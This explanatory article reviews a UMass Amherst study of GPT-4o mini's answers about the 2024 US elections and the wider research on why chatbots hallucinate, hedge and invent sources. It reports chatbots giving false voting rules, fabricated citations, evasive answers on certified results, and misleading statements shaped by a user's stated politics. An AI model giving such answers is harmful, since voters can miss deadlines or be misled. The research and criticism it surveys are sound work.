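# The UMass Amherst study of ChatGPT's answers about the 2024 US elections

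## What is the UMass study, and why was it in the news in October 2026?

On October 28, 2026, six days before the US midterm elections, the Albany, New York, public radio station WAMC ran a story about false election information from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *‘Bull$@#%’* (2026) covered research by a University of Massachusetts Amherst scholar and colleagues. Early voting was already well under way. Misleading attack ads are common at that stage of a campaign, as WAMC noted in its summary, but misinformation from a tool that many people use for quick fact-checks is a different problem.

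The UMass study, *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (Jang, McGregor and Neill, 2026), examined what ChatGPT told people about politics and voting shortly before the US elections of November 5, 2024. It concluded that ChatGPT largely failed to give them accurate and reliable information. The article appeared in *Information, Communication & Society*, an academic journal on the social side of digital technology.

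WAMC's headline doesn't name the article or its authors, so the link between the news story and the article is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The half-censored word in the headline appears in the article's title, and the headline also mentions the 2024 election. The station tagged the story with "ChatGPT" and "2024 elections", and one of the article's three authors teaches at UMass Amherst.

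### The authors

The UMass author is Heesoo Jang, an assistant professor of media law and ethics in the journalism department. Her staff page, UMass Amherst's *Heesoo Jang*, mentions an earlier job at the SNU FactCheck Center in South Korea, a fact-checking platform that Seoul National University set up with 31 Korean media outlets. She then earned a doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), with a dissertation on how governments, technology companies and news organizations frame the ethics of AI. A profile from her old school, UNC Hussman's *just the facts*, lists her research interests as democracy, media ethics and platform governance, meaning the rules technology companies use to decide what users see. Her appointment at Amherst began in September 2024 (UMass Amherst, 2024), about two months before the team collected its data.

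Both of her co-authors work at UNC. Shannon McGregor is an associate professor at the Hussman School of Journalism and Media who studies how media and technology shape democratic life. The university's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP) also lists her as a principal investigator on its page *Shannon McGregor*. CITAP's *Graduate Research Assistants* lists Lorcan Neill as a doctoral student and fellow. He works on content moderation and the political power of technology platforms. Local news calls the project "the UMass study," although two of its three authors are in North Carolina.

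Jang had described the idea in public before the team gathered any answers. In June 2024 she spoke at an academic conference on propaganda and polarization, where the media scholar Axel Bruns took notes. In *How Do AI-Based Chatbots Respond to Questions about Electoral Disinformation?*, Bruns (2024) recorded her argument that the makers of several AI tools build in a reluctance to commit on contested questions, because a firm answer might bring trouble for the company. She proposed putting critical questions to chatbots systematically and judging the answers on their clarity about democratic practices, their adherence to democratic norms and their possible consequences for democracy. These criteria are broader than factual accuracy. Jang also expected evasive answers before the test began, which is relevant when weighing a verdict as broad as "largely failed".

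### What was new in October 2026, and what was not

The ChatGPT answers in the study were two years old, though a headline about a "new study" in the last week of the 2026 campaign could lead readers to think they were about that campaign. Jang and colleagues collected the answers less than two weeks before election day in 2024, so no earlier than October 23. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI had released that July.

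The article appeared before the radio coverage on October 28. MediaWell, a research listing that the Social Science Research Council maintains, included it by August 26, 2026. The listing gives only the year 2026, so the exact publication date remains uncertain.

WAMC's coverage made it harder to tell that the study was about 2024. The station's first headline included the phrase "2024 election misinfo", but about half an hour later it retitled the story *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026), which left out the election year. Someone who saw only the later headline could easily think the study tested what chatbots were telling midterm voters that week. The study contains no evidence about that, and by 2026 OpenAI had replaced the model it tested several times.

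Jang and colleagues measured and sorted bad answers. They did not test a cure for misinformation, though the word "tackle" in both headlines might also suggest that they did. They end their article by calling for new ways to hold AI companies accountable, on the ground that the industry's voluntary safeguards are failing, but they do not test any. The study is easier to misread because research on using AI against misinformation had been in the news two weeks before. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reported work at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology on AI as a way to counter false election stories as fast as they spread. That research proposes AI as a remedy, whereas Jang and colleagues examine it as a source of bad information.

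Still, a station had good reason to report two-year-old data that week. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) points out that the 2024 presidential race was the first major US contest since large language models, the technology inside chatbots, became popular. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, three weeks after that year's midterms, so the 2026 midterms were the first in which voters could consult it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a February poll in which 39 percent of US voters were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. In *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*, Javaid (2026) reported for National Public Radio (NPR) on October 5 that people were already voting, and that some had asked AI to help them research their ballots or even choose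 a candidate. On the eve of the election, NPR's McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.

### Chatbots, language models and audits

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in written conversation. Its answers are composed by a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "In Ohio the polls close at", the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The program adds one of the likelier fragments to the sentence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training, in which people or other programs rate sample answers, teaches the model to respond helpfully to questions.

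The model generates answers from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and has no copy of Ohio's election law to look up. The same procedure can therefore produce a correct or an incorrect poll closing time, in equally fluent prose. Researchers call such incorrect answers "hallucinations". The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, which examined chatbots during the 2024 British general election, describes hallucinations as false, misleading or made-up information that a chatbot presents as fact. Some chatbots can also fetch web pages when asked a question and compose the answer from them, a method known as retrieval. The quality of the answer then depends on the pages as well as the model.

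Outsiders generally cannot inspect how a company has trained its model, but they can ask it things. An audit, in the sense that matters here, is a test in which researchers put chosen questions to a system from outside, record the answers and grade them. Audits vary a great deal in build:

- The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study* put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models on a near-daily schedule from July through November 2024. A design like that can detect a shift in the answers after a company updates its model.
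- Jang and colleagues took one model in one short period and used mixed methods, that is, counting combined with close reading. Close reading can catch an answer in which every sentence is true and the whole still misleads.
- *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), uses questions about the 2026 midterms, such as which party will win the Senate. Each question comes with a fixed pool of ten search results, so that a change in the answer cannot be due to a change in the web.

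However an audit is designed, its result depends on the model tested, the dates of testing, the wording of the questions and what the graders count as a good answer. Failure rates from different audits are therefore not directly comparable.

Farooq and de Vreese use "disinformation" for false information that someone creates specifically to mislead and cause harm, while "misinformation" can spread with harmless or unknown intentions. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline is not trying to keep anyone from voting, so its errors count as misinformation. The article's title refers to bullshit, which in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike misinformation, it may turn out to be true.

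### Why American voting rules are hard to answer from memory

The US Constitution lets each state set the times, places and manner of congressional elections unless Congress overrides it. Registration deadlines, identification requirements, mail-ballot rules and early-voting hours therefore vary by state, and North Dakota has no voter registration. *AI and Elections*, a test by States United, a group that works on election integrity, lists the questions voters routinely ask AI: how to register, where to vote, when the primary and general elections are, how mail voting works, and who is running. Most of these questions have different answers in different states, and the right polling place depends on the voter's address.

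An answer that holds in most of the country can therefore be wrong for the person asking. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) gives an example. Twenty-one states, including Texas, forbid voters to wear campaign clothing at the polls. When testers asked in January 2024 about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, OpenAI's GPT-4 replied that state law allowed it. Outsiders cannot tell how the model arrived at this answer, but a model trained on text from all fifty states can easily give the rule most states follow when the local rule is different.

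Outdated descriptions of voting rules can also remain available after the rules change. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a Nevada case from the same test, in which a response wrongly implied that people with felony convictions must go through a process to get their voting rights back. Nevada has restored those rights automatically on release from prison since July 2019. Before that, some people had to petition a court, and pages explaining the old procedure remained after the law changed. Those pages may have caused the error, but this is again a guess. A model's training text also stops at some date, which for GPT-4o mini was October 2023. Its answers could reflect a court ruling or new statute from 2024 only if someone supplied it, through retrieval or in the question. The training text also predated President Biden's withdrawal from the race in July 2024.

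### Wrong answers and false ads

In 2026, news coverage used the phrase "AI election misinformation" for two problems that have little in common beyond the technology. In one, a person asks a chatbot a question in good faith and gets a false or useless answer. In the other, a campaign or propagandist uses AI to make a false picture, voice or video and deliberately presents it to voters.

Deliberate use of AI in political ads grew sharply between the two elections. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considered this an undercount because AI is hard to detect. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

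Jang and colleagues studied the other problem, wrong answers from chatbots. Opponents and reporters can see an attack ad and reply to it, but a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. If it gives the wrong deadline, that person may have no reason to doubt it until the real deadline has passed. A rule requiring sponsors to label AI-made ads would not cover this kind of error. There is also no public archive of chatbot answers, so researchers who want to know how often such errors occur have to question the chatbot themselves and record its replies.

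## What did the researchers test, find and argue?

Jang and colleagues set out to judge ChatGPT's answers about politics and voting on their accuracy, quality and implications. Judging quality and implications let the team mark down an answer that contains no false statement, and most of what is distinctive or disputable in the study comes from these two criteria.

The researchers call their procedure a novel kind of audit. In their abstract, they don't quantify their conclusion that ChatGPT "largely failed", or say how many questions they asked or whether they used the ChatGPT app or OpenAI's programming interface. The choice matters because an app can add hidden instructions, web pages or a notice pointing to an official site, while a bare request through the interface returns only what the model writes.

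### Where the standard came from

Jang's June 2024 talk began with election denial and turned to AI later. According to Bruns, she pointed out that a majority of Republican nominees in the 2022 midterms had denied or questioned the result of the 2020 presidential election, and that similar groups had emerged in Brazil. She argued that most theories in her field still assume a stable democracy, and she wanted research to start from an open commitment to democratic norms. For elections, that means treating a fairly contested vote as an established norm and an ideal, and treating denial of the result as an especially serious breach.

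She had already held journalists to this standard. According to a UNC profile, she and others studied news about 2020 election deniers who ran for office in 2022 and found that journalists failed to clearly refute and condemn the politicians' illegitimate claims. In the talk, she extended the complaint to chatbots. Developers instruct some of these tools not to call either side of a "culture war" debate good or bad, and a tool with that instruction may treat a question about election integrity as another such debate. She called the result "bothsidesing" and thought it could damage public trust in democratic processes.

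Her three criteria (clarity, democratic norms, consequences) follow from this. Suppose someone asks whether the 2020 election was stolen, and a chatbot replies that many Americans believe so, that officials disagree and that the subject remains divisive. Each statement is true, but the answer would do badly on all three criteria. It doesn't explain how states count, check and certify votes, it presents a certified result as one opinion among several, and it gives a reader who accepts it less reason to trust the next count.

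The article keeps much of this plan. "Implications" is one of its three criteria, and it counts hedging as a harm. It puts factual accuracy first, though accuracy was not among the criteria in Bruns's notes. That makes the study easier to compare with other audits, because whether ChatGPT gave the wrong deadline doesn't depend on one's view of democratic norms.

### Four kinds of bad answer

Jang and colleagues name harms "such as" inaccuracies, hedging, bullshit and omissions, so the list may not be complete. They call these harms "potential" because an audit evaluates the answers but doesn't track what readers do with them. Other testers have collected answers that illustrate each one.

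Inaccuracy is the simplest problem. In a January 2024 test by AI Democracy Projects, Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians can vote by text message. Quartz noted in its report on the test that no US state allows this. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots moderate election questions, records a comparable mistake by ChatGPT, which answered that no member state makes voting in EU elections compulsory, although Belgium does.

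Quartz gives an example of hedging from the same January test. Anthropic's Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 presidential vote "a complex political issue", although official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win there.

Omissions can be harder to notice. AI Democracy Projects faulted GPT-4 for leaving out some of the ways a person could vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, found similar omissions across languages. Questions in Spanish more often drew answers that had the core fact right but lacked the exceptions or details a voter would need to act on it. An answer could give the correct deadline for returning a mail ballot, for example, without mentioning that the envelope also needs a witness's signature.

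An invented source is probably the clearest sign of bullshit. *Basic truths and blatant errors* (2024), from the University of Maryland's Capital News Service, describes how reporters there asked ChatGPT in October 2024 for links to articles it had cited. None of the links worked properly. The reporters could not verify that one of the articles, a supposed Politico piece about Kamala Harris's "frustrating start as vice president", existed. The reference had a title, an outlet and an exact date, but the date was October 11, 2023, more than two and a half years after she took office, which doesn't fit an article about her start.

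Graders need different evidence for each category. They can check an inaccuracy against a state election office's website. To find an omission, they have to decide what the person asking needed to know, and every short answer leaves something out. To find hedging, they have to decide that the facts are settled. Bullshit is the hardest to grade because Frankfurt defines it by the speaker's indifference to the truth, which graders can only infer from signs such as dead links. The categories also overlap, since a made-up article is a sign of bullshit and also an inaccuracy.

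Two careful teams could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about how many answers failed. Researchers usually guard against this by having two people grade the same answers separately and then measuring how far they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them. If a fault is rare, two graders who nearly always mark "no" will agree most of the time without having noticed the same things. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

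κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. Graders who agree on 90 percent of answers when chance alone would give 80 percent have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A measure such as kappa matters more for hedging and bullshit than for wrong dates, because marking them depends more on the grader's judgment. The abstract does not report any such measure.

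### From sorting speech to producing it

Jang and colleagues argue that the move from social media to generative AI has changed the kind of power technology companies hold, a change they consider "a fundamental evolution in platform power". They call the older kind curative governance, in which a company provides information by curating, or sorting, what people have said, and the newer kind generative governance, in which the company generates the speech itself.

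The researchers call for new forms of accountability because rules for companies that host other people's speech fit chatbots badly. When a user posts about a polling place on a social media site, the company decides whether the post stays up and who sees it, and may attach a warning, but the user wrote the words. If they are false, others can contradict the user, and researchers can at least in principle compare what people posted with what the company showed. When someone asks a chatbot about the same polling place, a model composes a new answer, shaped by the company's choice of training text, guidelines for rating sample answers and instructions that accompany each question. Nobody outside the company wrote that answer, and perhaps nobody but the person who asked will ever read it.

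The legal scholar Gilad Abiri had made a similar distinction two years earlier in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024). He described generative AI as a third kind of algorithm that joins search engines and social media and specializes in producing human-like content. Jang and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is a shift from one form of governance to another.

Calling the change "fundamental" may overstate it, because social media companies arguably always did more than sort content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* distinguishes the disciplinary power that platforms use when they enforce rules after the fact from a productive power that works in advance. A length limit, a share button and a public count of likes all affect what people write before any moderator sees it. Sorting was also powerful. The *Large-Scale,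 Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* cites years of research in which even minor differences in how companies curate information had significant effects on public opinion.

Jang and colleagues could reasonably reply that encouraging people to write in a certain way is different from writing for them. A chatbot can invent a Politico article that Politico never ran, whereas a ranking system can only promote articles that already exist, including false ones. A chatbot can also adapt its answers to the reader. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the laboratory's own account of the longitudinal study it was involved in, says that language models are capable of potentially subtler and more persuasive behavior than social media. That claim is about what the models can do, not how much chatbots actually persuade voters.

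Chatbots also blur the line between sorting and writing, since they do both. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that companies with generative products still play a curatorial role. That role is harder to see because the product merges its material into one answer, while a search engine would show a ranked list. AI summaries in search engines openly combine sorting and writing, with a ranking system selecting pages and a model writing a paragraph from them.

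In 2024, testers for Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* typed election questions into Google search. The company's AI Overview feature produced nothing, though it did answer a question about climbing Mount Everest. Google referred to "election-related restrictions" but did not specify them. Deciding which topics a system may discuss is a familiar kind of content moderation, except that the company is moderating its own product's speech.

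ChatGPT has since become more of a mixture of selection and generation, with both in a single reply. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT users across the United States could now get information from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles voting rules with state and local officials. People gather and check the registration deadlines, and a model writes the answer that contains them.

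The distinction still holds in these cases if it separates two things a company can do, often within the same answer. It is less convincing as a history in which one form of power replaces another. The narrower version may even be more useful for accountability, because an investigator can ask whether a wrong answer came from the system selecting a bad page or the model misstating a good one.

### When is hedging a fault?

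Calling an evasive answer harmful assumes that a better answer would have been definite. This is plainly true when someone asks about a state's registration deadline, because there is only one correct answer. But a chatbot plainly isn't failing people when it declines to tell them which candidate deserves their vote. The argument concerns the questions in between, where the facts are settled but one political camp disputes them.

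Cen, one of the longitudinal study's researchers, defended cautious answers in an interview with Fortune (2025), saying that there is "value in allowing for frictions and slowing things down". She thought it could be better for a model to begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop, with more room for nuance and depth. Developers may instead want it to give a perfectly personalized answer in one go. If she is right, an audit that grades only the first reply to each question may count a reasonable opening as hedging or omission.

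But her advice fits questions of opinion much better than questions of fact. Friction doesn't help someone who wants to know whether officials upheld the count in Georgia, and someone in a hurry may stop at the first reply. A fair test could allow a follow-up question on contested policy but require an immediate, direct answer on procedure and certified results.

A more political objection is that the standard is partisan. Jang's starting point was election denial among Republican candidates, so penalizing balance on this subject will mostly penalize answers that accommodate Republican claims. The problem extends beyond this study. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, a background paper for a meeting on language models and civic debate, cites research in which optimizing models for truthfulness can produce a left-leaning bias, and infers that efforts to make a model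 "unbiased" could make it somewhat less truthful. A company that wants customers in both parties therefore has a reason to hedge, and some of those customers will see graders who penalize hedging as partisan.

The best answer to the charge of partisanship is that courts, recounts and certification exist to settle who won, so a grader can defer to them without holding any view about the parties. Under the same rule, a chatbot would lose marks for hedging about a certified Republican victory. Whether a study has applied the rule evenly depends on its questions. A study is much easier to defend if it includes disputed claims from both sides and fixes before grading which matters count as settled. Otherwise, "adherence to democratic norms" could stretch to cover policy disagreements that no court or election board has resolved, and in those cases the charge would have some force.

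### One model, one company, one fortnight

Poor answers from GPT-4o mini to ordinary election questions, days before a presidential vote, would be enough to establish a problem with a leading company's product, even though only one model was tested. The choice of a small model is easy to defend, because in 2024 people using ChatGPT without paying got GPT-4o mini once they had used up their allowance of the larger GPT-4o. Many members of the public therefore used it, even if it was not OpenAI's best model. The result is only weak evidence of how the larger model would have done.

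The study's ChatGPT results also can't represent the whole industry, though Jang and colleagues conclude that "voluntary industry safeguards" are failing. Companies moderated election prompts very differently in 2024. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, only 2 percent of election prompts got past Google's moderation and received an answer from Gemini, while ChatGPT applied little moderation to most prompts, so ChatGPT's answers are poor evidence about Google's safeguards. A chatbot that refuses nearly everything makes few false statements, but its users learn little from it, and a grader would have to decide whether a refusal is an omission or a sensible precaution.

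AI products that use related technology can still answer election questions differently. Proof News asked five AI products about five election myths, and only Perplexity, an AI search engine that Proof News describes as also built on ChatGPT, debunked all of them. Features a company adds to a model, such as search, may matter as much to a voter as the model itself.

The timing is also both a strength and a weakness. Many people look up where to vote in the last fortnight before an election, so errors then are more serious than errors in spring, but the study covers only that short period. The longitudinal study, by contrast, collected more than 16 million answers, as MIT CSAIL reports, which is equivalent to putting its full set of questions to every model about 110 times. In *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, a news story for *Science*, Zhao (2025) reported significant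 shifts in the models' behavior that coincided with updates and election events. A team that gathers its answers in one short period cannot tell whether the model's behavior was typical or whether its answers were getting better or worse.

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring, which would show lawmakers and citizens what influence AI has on politics and help them shape it. Continuous monitoring is the better design for tracking change, though it doesn't replace close reading.

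ChatGPT's answers may also depend on who is asking. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, reported on a comparison of its election answers with the memory feature on and off. Memory lets the program use details from earlier conversations in new ones. Direct voting advice was rare in both conditions, and judges found an outright endorsement of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for such advice. However, the structure of the answers differed significantly, including how they cited government websites. Because the comparison dates from 2026, its findings cannot be assumed to apply to GPT-4o mini's answers. It still gives later auditors a reason to test more than one account, since a researcher's blank account may not receive the same answers as a regular user's.

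## Why does a chatbot give false, evasive or careless answers about an election?

The same chatbot can give a false registration deadline, evade a question about a certified result and cite an article that doesn't exist, all for different reasons. The の causes include how the model learns from text, how developers train and score it afterwards, the rules companies add, and the web pages the chatbot fetches. Outsiders can seldom trace a particular answer to a particular cause, but they can show which causes operate in general. For example, researchers now have a mathematical explanation of why chatbots guess, and they have measured guessing in many tests.

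### Prediction without a store of checked facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that isn't labeled as true or false. Fortune (2024) reported that in the January 2024 test by AI Democracy Projects, chatbots sent voters to polling places that don't exist. A model can easily predict a school's name, a street number and a matching ZIP code from thousands of similar addresses, but the county may not have put a polling place at the resulting address.

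Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors drawn at random. A language model assigns each statement a probability, so it can double as a judge: statements above a certain probability count as valid, and the rest count as errors. A model that judges badly gives false statements too much probability or true ones too little, and it will therefore write false ones. The exact relation is:

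error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers and E the number of wrong ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so V/E is close to zero. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's own output and the share of real text to which it assigns a high probability. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. So if a model misclassifies 10 percent of statements about polling places, roughly 20 percent or more of what it writes about them will be wrong.

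The proof covers a model after pretraining but before the further training that turns it into a product such as ChatGPT. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala has no separate notion of truth and treats anything the training documents could contain as a fact. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A model that repeats an outdated deadline from an old county web page is therefore not hallucinating, even if a voter misses the current deadline as a result.

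### Old text and thin text

When a chatbot's training data ends before an election, older text about the same subject fills the gap, so its answers don't show that anything is missing. Election Day fell on November 3 in 2020, November 8 in 2022 and November 5 in 2024, and the state deadlines counted back from it moved too. A model with no text from 2024 can still write a fluent answer from text about earlier deadlines. Fortune reported that chatbots in the January test gave illogical responses based on dated information. The same problem arises with candidates nominated after the training cutoff.

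The fact-checking organization PolitiFact encountered the training cutoff in May 2023, when it gave ChatGPT 40 tests and described the free version as "frozen in time". In half of the tests, the chatbot made a mistake, wouldn't answer or reached a different conclusion from the fact-checkers. But it thoroughly debunked several fraud claims about the 2020 election. This difference would make sense if coverage matters, because reporters and courts had written about those claims at length before the model's training ended.

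Local rules have the opposite problem, since even current text about them is scarce. Kalai and colleagues give a second result for "arbitrary facts", where no pattern connects one answer to the next. A pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

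The address of a precinct's polling place fits this description well. It may be on a single county page, while the date of a presidential election is on millions of pages. The address also can't be inferred from that of the next precinct's polling place.

Other voting rules follow patterns, and the result doesn't apply directly to them. Many states close their polls at 7 or 8 p.m., so a model can do fairly well without having seen a particular state's law. It then makes errors where a state departs from the pattern. Texas's rule on campaign hats may be an example.

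Sometimes the question is incomplete, as when someone asks for the registration deadline without naming a state. A good reply would ask which state the person votes in. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out cases where nobody can judge the answer from the question alone.

### Why training rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further in the hope of reducing false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this training because the field grades models the way schools grade exams, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know."

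Plain accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can never score worse than abstaining, however weak the evidence for it. Suppose a model's best candidate for a state's voter registration deadline has a 60 percent chance of being right. Giving that date earns an expected 0.6 points, and even a date with a 5 percent chance of being right would earn an expected 0.05.

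Now let a wrong answer cost 3 points. The same guess is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and it should answer. The two options break even at 75 percent. In general, if developers want a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the penalty for a mistake has to be:

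penalty = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1, and 90 percent gives a penalty of 9. For 75 percent the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, but it takes only a few minutes to follow the advice "I don't know, ask your county election office." Someone who thinks a wrong deadline is nine times as bad as a right one is good should want an answer only when the model is more than 90 percent sure.

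Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know." The tenth might give partial credit, but its rubric suggested that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. On tests like these, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

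This account of the incentives is convincing, but the paper doesn't include an experiment showing that models stop guessing when a company changes the scoring. Benchmarks also affect a model only when a company trains toward them or uses their scores to choose between versions. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and it suits the company to blame benchmarks used by the whole field. OpenAI could have published how often its product was wrong. When the technology site The Decoder repeatedly asked for error rates in general search results in 2024, OpenAI replied only vaguely that it "continuously looks to improve".

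Some evidence suggests that later training weakens the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, so answers it rated at 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, they matched less closely. A developer who wants a model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold needs that confidence to match its accuracy.

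### Why some answers won't commit

Rewarding a chatbot for guessing should make its answers too definite, so evasive answers need another explanation. Jang's explanation was that companies make their chatbots reluctant to take a position on contested questions. Outsiders usually can't read the companies' rules, but differences between products support her explanation.

In the two weeks before the 2024 British general election, the Reuters Institute asked three chatbots 100 questions about it. Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered, and usually did so directly. All three rely on large language models, so the technology alone can't explain Gemini's refusals, which were probably due to a company policy.

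Rules can also make an answer firmer. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) says that every model in the January test got only one same query right. They all gave accurate evidence that the 2020 election was not stolen, probably because the companies had installed filters against conspiracy theories. Yet in the same test Claude hedged about the fraud allegations in Georgia. Perhaps the safeguards worked for the familiar national claim but not for the state version. Newer rumors are even less likely to have a filter. Shortly before the 2024 vote, Proof News found that most leading chatbots rejected or debunked rumors about truckloads of fake ballots and faulty voting machines, but ChatGPT did not.

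*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of noncommittal language. It examines "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" that let a writer avoid a firm statement. GPT-4o mini, the model in the UMass study, used weasel words in 83 percent of its answers to prompts about political opinions and in 91 percent of its answers to one set of prompts about American conspiracy theories.

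The first figure may be harmless, since a chatbot has good reason not to take sides on tax policy. The second is harder to excuse, though a qualifier can be accurate when the evidence is incomplete. Neither figure measures how often the model hedged about a certified election result.

Training on human ratings may add to the problem. When Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models from Meta before and after such training, weasel words in political answers rose by around 9.8 percent. Instructions matter too. When the team told models in separate consumer and advice scenarios to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, GPT-4o mini made more unverified claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more weasel words. Those scenarios weren't about elections, but a company that wants to inform voters without offending either party has a comparable conflict.

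A user's stated politics can also change the answer. When Liang and colleagues added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to their political prompts, one large Llama model used empty rhetoric in 36 percent of its answers, up from 4 percent, and made literally true but misleading statements in 19 percent, up from none. A voter who mentions a party while asking about a policy may therefore get a worse answer.

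### When a chatbot searches the web

Retrieval gets around the training cutoff, but it can introduce errors of its own. The system has to turn the question into a search, choose among the results and write an answer from them, and it can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a county still has its 2022 early-voting schedule online, and that page ranks above the new one. The model may accurately report the old hours and link to a genuine government website. The link makes the wrong answer look more reliable than a wrong guess from memory.

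The wording of a question can bring a partisan page into a chatbot's search results. A question about why drop boxes are illegal in a state uses words that are more likely to appear on a campaign's website than on an election office's. If the search returns the campaign's page, the model may summarize the campaign's legal theory as though it were the law.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they note that scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Searches are most likely to be inconclusive for small jurisdictions with poor websites. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* goes further, saying that chatbots cannot reliably tell people how or where to vote. It opens with a Columbia University experiment in which researchers gave eight AI search products 200 news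 articles from twenty publishers. The experiment only indirectly supports that conclusion, because handling news articles is a different task from finding this year's polling place.

### Is a careless answer "bullshit"?

Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in *On Bullshit*. He wrote that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't need to. A bullshitter hides his "enterprise" by seeming to inform people while doing something else, such as trying to impress them.

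In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied this idea to chatbots in a paper also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. As Liang and colleagues summarize it, the paper separates "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also misleads people about his motives. The philosophers argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, they come from its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text. They are more cautious about calling its output hard bullshit, because that depends on whether a program can have intentions at all.

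They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, whereas a model produces true and false answers by the same procedure.

The essay *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Hicks and his colleagues misapply Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to a system that is not an agent. On this view, indifference is an attitude, like that of a student who bluffs in an exam but could care about the right answer. A system without beliefs or aims can't have that attitude. *On Chat AI and BS*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, agrees that language models have a problem with truth but says it is "not exactly the same problem" as the human one.

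Hicks and his colleagues considered a version of this objection, which is that a rock can't care about truth either, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like attempts to say something true. That explains why the label is tempting, but it doesn't show that the program has an attitude toward truth. The charge is easier to justify when it is made against people. A company that offers voters a fluent text generator without checking its answers about deadlines can be careless about truth in the ordinary sense, whatever goes on inside the model.

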